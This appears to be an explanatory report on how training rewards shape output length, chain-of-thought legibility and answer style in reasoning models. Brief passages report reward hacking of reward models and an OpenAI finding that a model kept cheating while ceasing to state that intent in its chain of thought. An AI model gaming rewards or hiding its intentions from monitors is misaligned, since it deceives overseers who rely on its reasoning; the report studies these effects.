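To see how often such reversals happen, Weng and colleagues applied GR3 to stored answers from training. It reversed 11.7% of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.3% with the same scores converted to pass or fail. They then trained with a version of GR3 that set each reversed advantage to zero. This version kept 87% of the improvement in quality from reinforcement learning, compared with 75% for ordinary GR3, at nearly the same length, so reversals account for part of the quality that ordinary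 GR3 loses.

They compared the methods on instruction following, difficult open-ended requests and creative writing. The table gives average length, including reasoning, and the share of the average quality gain that each method kept. GRLC is a method from the chip company NVIDIA that also adjusts rewards for length:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,792 tokens, 0% | 6,571 tokens, 0% |
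| Quality reward only | 4,207 tokens, 100% | 7,199 tokens, 100% |
| GR3 | 2,824 tokens, 75.5% | 4,780 tokens, 70.2% |
| GRLC | 2,877 tokens, 74.9% | 4,935 tokens, 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 2,845 tokens, 102.0% | 4,904 tokens, 98.4% |

GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and each of its results comes from a single training run. The averages also don't show that its score for instruction following fell from 53.0 to 40.1 under the quality reward alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS, while its scores on the other two tests rose sharply.

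GR3 probably did worse here than in Li and colleagues' chat tests because it had to cut output well below its original length, which is harder than removing text that training has just added. In the chat tests, ordinary training doubled the length of answers, and GR3 kept them at about their original length. Here, ordinary training added only about 10%, and all three methods cut output to roughly a quarter below its original length.

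### Collapse and runaway growth in one study

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) saw output length fail in both directions. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. Their full reward combined correctness and format with a rubric score for the reasoning and a length term:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.15\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{256}\right)$$

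They also trained without the length term, and with the outcome reward alone:

| Reward | Length during training | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | Not applicable | 65.2% | 56.7% |
| Outcome only | Fell to almost nothing | 75.2% | 62.2% |
| Outcome and rubric | Kept growing and became unstable | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| Outcome, rubric and length | Stayed stable | 78.0% | 65.8% |

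The collapse happened without any length penalty. Accuracy on MMAU, a multiple-choice test, still rose by 10 points, so the model could evidently improve at these questions with almost no written reasoning. The rubric reversed the trend because longer reasoning could meet more of its criteria, as in the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. The team capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, which limited the growth.

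That cap also limited the effect of the length term. The term changes by 0.6 points between an empty output and one of 1,024 tokens, while a right answer earns 0.9, so length alone could not make a wrong answer score above a right one. Length and the rubric together could. When Yu and colleagues increased the weight on length from 0.15 to 0.20, accuracy fell to 77.2% on MMAU and 64.4% on MMAR, no better than without the term. Each test has 1,000 questions, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

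A narrowing spread of output lengths during training may be an early warning that a model is getting worse. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained Qwen3 models without an answer key, treating the model's most common answer as correct. The standard deviation of output length fell to 400–650 tokens, compared with 800–1,500 when they used true answers. This happened before a fall in the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. A length penalty would narrow the spread anyway, so this signal may be less useful in runs that include one.

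### Concise training data

Developers can also teach brevity before reinforcement learning, through the examples a model imitates. The data-curation company DatologyAI tested this in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The company trained one set of models on a public collection of examples and another on its own curated version, which favours short, correct answers.

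At 4 billion parameters, the curated model was 14.2 percentage points more accurate across 20 tests and needed 2.3 times less computation per correct answer. Those figures imply its answers were a little over half as long. The curation changed the quality of the examples as well as their length, so the gain in accuracy can't be credited to brevity. The result does show that a model can learn to write less and answer better at the same time.

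DatologyAI's main comparison is between its curated model and Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length. The curated model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and 69.1% accuracy, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and 70.4%. The two models differ in much more than the length of their training examples, and their answer lengths overlapped so little that the company could not compare their accuracy at equal length.

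Long reasoning still helped with some tasks. DatologyAI sorted the tests into eight groups by ability, and the reasoning models beat the curated ones in four groups at 2 billion parameters and in one at 4 billion. The curated and reasoning models also got different questions right, so the curated models had not simply learned to do the same reasoning in fewer words. The company concludes that reasoning needs its own training examples.

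## How do hidden reasoning and the visible answer come to differ in style?

Hidden reasoning and the visible answer differ in style because training usually rewards them for different things. The chain of thought earns reward mainly by leading to a right answer, so it can be repetitive, cryptic or written in two languages. The visible answer also earns reward for how it reads. But the same model writes both parts, so habits can pass from one to the other. Developers can adjust the two parts separately, and the style of visible answers has changed noticeably between releases in 2026. Companies describe these changes but seldom show which training choice caused them.

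### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

A reasoning-trained model writes a chain of thought $z$ and then a visible answer $a$. A typical reward for the two together is

$$R = c(a) + w\,q(a)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong, $q$ is a reward model's score for the answer, and $w$ is the weight on that score. The chain of thought $z$ does not appear in the formula. It affects the reward only by changing the answer that follows.

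DeepSeek trained R1 in roughly this way. In the last stage, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the reward model for safety scored the whole output. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training with them for longer encouraged the model to exploit the reward model's errors.

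Suppose a model writes four outputs for one question, some of them with a chain of thought that mixes English and Chinese. A clear answer scores 0.8 with the reward model, a clumsy one scores 0.2, and $w$ is 1:

| Chain of thought | Visible answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | Right and clear | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| Mixed | Right and clear | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| One language | Wrong but clear | 0.8 | −0.6 |
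| Mixed | Right but clumsy | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The advantages of the clear answers sum to +0.2 and the clumsy answer's advantage is −0.2, so training makes clear answers more common. The advantages of the mixed chains of thought also sum to +0.2, so mixing becomes more common too. Over many questions, clear answers will keep their advantage because the reward model scores clarity directly. Mixing will keep an advantage only if it tends to occur with better answers, and otherwise its frequency can drift in either direction.

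A reward for the visible answer can also change the chain of thought. Unless developers prevent this, the training update applies the same advantage to every token, including those in the reasoning. If a model drafts its answer in the chain of thought, a polite draft will often lead to a polite answer, and rewarding that answer will reinforce both. The model also uses the same parameters for the reasoning and the answer, so a phrase that becomes more likely in one may become more likely in the other.

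### R1's mixing of languages

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. Its base model had learned mainly from text in those two languages, and no part of R1-Zero's reward favoured keeping to one of them. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

If 900 of the 1,000 words in a chain of thought are in the target language, the consistency reward is 0.9. A right answer adds one point, so consistency can't make up for an error. A right answer after an evenly mixed chain of thought earns 1.5 points in total, while a wrong answer after a perfectly consistent one earns 1.

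Among right answers, however, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a gap of only 0.1 in the language reward count as much as a wrong answer. The same can happen with length penalties on easy questions.

DeepSeek tested this reward in a separate experiment with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the reward, the chains of thought became less consistent as training continued. With it, they stayed consistent, maths results were about the same, and coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss to make the reasoning easier to read.

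The drop in performance may mean that mixing languages helps a model reason, since a term may be shorter or more exact in one language than in the other. But any added reward takes up part of the training signal that would otherwise concern correctness, and that could also lower performance. A control run that rewards a harmless, unrelated feature would help separate the two explanations.

### Hard-to-read chains of thought

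A chain of thought in a single language can still be impossible to follow, and researchers disagree on how to measure legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts several definitions. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) define legibility by how well a weaker model can use the text to reject bad answers. Emmons and colleagues (2025) use an AI judge to estimate whether a person could read and follow the reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues (2025) ask people directly whether they can follow it.

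According to the paper, judgements by people or strong models may be a poor guide to whether a weaker reader could follow the text. A chain of thought may also read well line by line but leave out an important step. If a proof reads "by symmetry, the other case is the same", a strong model may fill in the missing argument, but a weaker one can only take the claim on trust.

Text that people find hard to read can still be good training material. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on R1's chains of thought, and on summaries and explanations of them. The models trained on the original chains performed best, although 100 participants rated those chains the least interpretable.

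Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning-trained models in 2025 and found that all except Claude produced chains of thought with passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave readable answers. The reasoning became harder to read on harder questions. When a model had to answer from the readable passages alone, accuracy fell by 53%. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, attempts with readable reasoning were no more or less likely to succeed than those with unreadable reasoning.

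Removing the unreadable passages lowered accuracy, which shows that the model used something in them. But removing part of a clear argument would also lower accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that the passages needed to be unreadable. The comparison of repeated attempts tests this more directly, and it gives no sign that unreadable text helps. The results are consistent with a reward that doesn't constrain style, which can let odd wording spread even when it isn't useful.

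Developers could reward readable reasoning, but rewarding how reasoning looks may make it less honest. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing that it meant to. A reward based on counting words in one language carries less of this risk than one based on a judge's opinion of the content, because the model can earn it without changing what the reasoning reveals.

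### Effort and the length of the answer

Developers can control how many tokens a Claude model uses with a setting called effort, which ranges from low to max. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5* explains that the setting controls how much the model thinks rather than how much it writes to the user. Opus 5's visible answers are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, and lowering effort can reduce its thinking without reliably shortening its answers.

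Suppose Opus 5 writes 4,000 tokens of thinking and an answer of 800 tokens. If lower effort halves the thinking, the total falls by 42%, from 4,800 to 2,800 tokens. The developer pays less, but the user still has 800 tokens to read.

Anthropic recommends asking the model for a shorter answer. In its sample instruction, it asks for brief answers with short disclaimers, and for a summary unless the user wants a full explanation. If the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) is long, Anthropic suggests adding a reminder near the end. Opus 5 also often writes longer reports and other files than earlier models did, and shortening these takes a separate instruction.

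Other Claude models have different defaults. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model adjusts the length of its answer to how complex it judges the task to be, so a simple lookup gets a short answer and an open-ended analysis a much longer one. Anthropic gives a similar description of Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the whole range, calls Opus 5 an exception to a general trend towards shorter answers. The visible and hidden parts vary separately across these models:

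| Model | Visible text | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Length depends on the task's judged complexity | Off unless the developer switches it on |
| Sonnet 5 | Length depends on the task's complexity | On by default |
| Opus 5 | Longer answers and more commentary during tasks | On by default; can be off at high effort or below |
| Fable 5.1 | Less formatting and fewer updates during tasks | Always available; the model may skip it on easy questions |

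The effort setting sometimes changes very little, because a model can skip its thinking. The software developer Simon Willison asked Fable 5.1 to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a text format for images. It used 1,998 output tokens at low effort and 1,977 at medium, and neither run showed any reasoning. The totals would have included thinking tokens, so the model apparently drew the image without thinking first both times. This was a single prompt, but it shows why a total token count is a poor measure of thinking or verbosity.

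The guides show that developers can change one part without changing the other, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic rewarded the parts separately. Opus 5's longer answers could come from preference training, from the examples it imitated, or from practice on long tasks in which detailed reports helped. The effort setting must also depend on some kind of training, but the guides don't describe it. Company guides like these explain what a model does and how developers can change it, but seldom which training choice produced the behaviour.

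### Corrections that the user sees

According to Anthropic, Opus 5 checks its work without being asked and is good at catching and fixing its own mistakes. Instructions such as "double-check your answer" make it check too much, so Anthropic advises developers to delete them, which saves tokens without lowering quality. Researchers have measured similar rechecking of settled answers in open models.

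The model also tells users about its corrections more often than earlier Claude models did. Older chat models rarely withdrew a statement unprompted. Anthropic notes that such announcements can be unwelcome in a product. Its sample instruction limits them to errors that would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions, and the model should fix other errors without mentioning them.

Unlike a correction in the chain of thought, a visible correction can stop a user from acting on the model's earlier mistake. Suppose a model tells a user that a bug is in the login page, then runs a test and finds it in the database. If the model doesn't report this, the user may keep editing the login page. But if the model misnames a variable and fixes it before anyone has used the code, announcing the fix only makes the answer longer. How often a model should visibly correct itself therefore depends on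 what the user has already read and may act on.

Training could encourage a model to announce corrections too often if raters take the announcements as a sign of honesty, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this. Long tasks may also create more occasions for correction, because the model writes to the user before it has finished the work.

### Reasoning that leaks into the answer

The model writes markers to separate its hidden reasoning from the visible answer, and software uses them to decide what to show. If the model misplaces a marker or leaves out the expected ones, the user sees reasoning that was meant to stay hidden.

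Anthropic describes two such faults in Opus 5 that occasionally occur when developers switch thinking off. In one, the model writes internal tags into its answer, including tags that normally enclose thinking. In the other, it writes out a call to a tool, such as a search, as ordinary text. The software doesn't recognise the call, so the tool never runs. The stray text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. This is most common in work that uses many tools.

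Telling a model not to think makes it more likely to leak tags into the visible answer, and Anthropic advises developers to remove that instruction. A general rule against internal tags works better than one that names the thinking tags. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that naming a tag puts it into the text the model is continuing, which could make the model more likely to write it.

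The main remedy is to leave thinking on and lower the effort. Anthropic reports that, for most tasks, this also gives better results than switching thinking off at a similar cost. Developers can't switch thinking off in several later models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The fault would make sense if Opus 5 was trained mostly with thinking on and still tended to reason when it was off. The guide doesn't provide enough evidence to confirm this, since it gives no rates and doesn't describe the training.

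Some users suspect a subtler leak, in which the answer stays within its markers but reads like reasoning. In a post on slhck.info (2026), one user complains that Claude, when revising a document, writes the new version as a rebuttal of errors the reader never saw. The user compares this to reasoning tokens spilling into the answer and suspects that reinforcement learning causes it. A simpler explanation is that the model has the old draft and the user's criticisms in its context and writes as though the reader had them too, a mistake human editors also make. Researchers could test the first explanation by comparing such passages in one model's answers with thinking on and off, or before and after reinforcement learning.

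Outsiders can't easily check Claude's answers against its reasoning, because developers who want to see Opus 5's thinking receive a summary, and the model may refuse to write out its reasoning word for word. A summary is edited prose, so it can look much tidier than the original reasoning.

### Style changes between releases

The style of visible answers is easier to measure than that of hidden reasoning. Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, published figures on Claude Opus 5.5 on 26 September 2026, four days after the model's release. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reproduces the figures, which cover answers produced with a high level of reasoning in August and September. Ten of the 12 measures moved in the direction Arena considers better. Opus 5.5 wrote shorter sentences than Opus 5, but its answers were longer on average than those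 of any other Opus model in the comparison.

Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), from a marketing agency, uses a more controlled design. Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles on the same 9,974 topics, all published before ChatGPT. It counted words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model used at least twice as often as people did. It also scored a sample of articles for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* gives many of the absolute figures:

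| Text measured | Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena answers | Words per answer | 453 | 481 |
| Arena answers | Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Arena answers | Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Arena answers | Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Graphite articles | Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Graphite articles | Difference from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 |
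| Graphite articles | Mannered prose, from 0 to 100 | 16.75 | 10.57 |
| Graphite articles | Overused expressions | 2,666 | 2,548 |

The average answer has about 37 sentences for Opus 5 and 48 for Opus 5.5, estimated by dividing words per answer by words per sentence. The average Opus 5.5 answer also has about 6.5 fewer em dashes and two fewer semicolons. Replacing each of these with a full stop would add eight or nine sentences, most of the increase of about 11. This is an upper estimate, because em dashes often come in pairs around a phrase. Still, much of the fall in sentence length may come from different punctuation rather than simpler ideas.

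The rise in answer length is less certain than the change in punctuation. It is only 28 words, or 6%, and people may have asked different questions in the two periods. Arena's answers from Opus 5.5 can only have come from the first few days after its release. Graphite avoids differences in questions by giving every model the same topics, but it measured articles, in which Opus 5 used em dashes at only a fifth of its Arena rate. The type of text can therefore affect punctuation more than many new releases do.

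Models may also replace one habit with another. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a developer searched his coding sessions and found that Opus 5 used double hyphens where earlier models had used em dashes. Counting only em dashes would make this look like an improvement. Graphite found that Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also used "this matters" at 116 times the human rate.

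The measure of word use is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies in human and model writing, and $M$ is the average of the two, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The overall difference in word use between a model and human web articles is zero if both use every word equally often. It fell by 19% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but the number of overused expressions fell by only 4%. These results are compatible because a phrase that drops from 50 times the human rate to three times still counts as overused, even though the overall difference shrinks. Neither figure measures accuracy or clarity, and human web articles are not always a good standard for a chat answer.

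The scores for mannered prose need more caution because Claude Opus 5 assigned them. It did not know who had written each text, but it could still favour or penalise a style like its own. Human articles averaged 6.65, and Opus 5.5 scored about 1.6 times as high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only about 1.2 times as high as people, but its overall word use was further from theirs than GPT-5.6 Sol's was, at a distance of 0.109 compared with 0.101.

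Menow's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* reports Arena's finding that hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably" also became much more common in Opus 5.5. In Graphite's articles, GPT-6 Astra used "does not establish" 275 times as often as Opus 5.5, but neither count measures whether the models' expressed confidence matches their accuracy.

### Published style rules

Companies also publish the style they intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI reorganised an earlier version, it gave style two chapters. One sets out a warm, empathetic and helpful default manner, and the other covers formatting and delivery, including bullet points, code snippets and spoken conversation. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented tests of how well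 OpenAI's models follow the document, which includes defaults for honesty and style.

OpenAI has pursued similar aims in its product updates. The March update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut caveats. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* reports that OpenAI promised clearer writing from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with less jargon and fewer odd turns of phrase. Graphite's results for GPT-6 Astra don't test that promise, because Astra is a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* also recommends that developers set clear and concrete length limits, and its sample instruction begins with a default of three to six sentences.

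Anthropic says it worked on Opus 5.5's writing, so a change in its style is less likely to be accidental. But Graphite's Greg Druck doubts that AI companies have much control over their models' writing habits. He argues that they can remove the most obvious habits but can run only a limited number of tests, and that new habits appear in each version. Opus 5.5 fits this description, since it uses almost no em dashes but nearly as many overused expressions as before.

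System prompts affect style as well as training. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, as Willison (2026) notes. The instructions for Fable that bubbles.town compares include a rule to use the minimum formatting needed for clarity and to answer simple questions in prose. App users see the combined effect of training and this rule, but developers who use the same model without the app's prompt do not. Instructions can also remain in use after a model no longer has the habit they were written to correct. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so an old instruction against bullet points may remove structure that an answer needs.

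Training on user votes may also affect style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how length and formatting affected votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed Arena), and found that the site's model rankings changed after controlling for both. A developer who trained on such votes would therefore reward style as well as content.

A published rule can reach a model through the examples it imitates, the instructions to raters, a reward model or the system prompt. To find out which one changed the style, a developer would have to train copies of the model, changing one of these at a time, and then give every copy the same questions and system prompt. Measuring style in both the chain of thought and the answer would also show how much a reward for one had changed the other.
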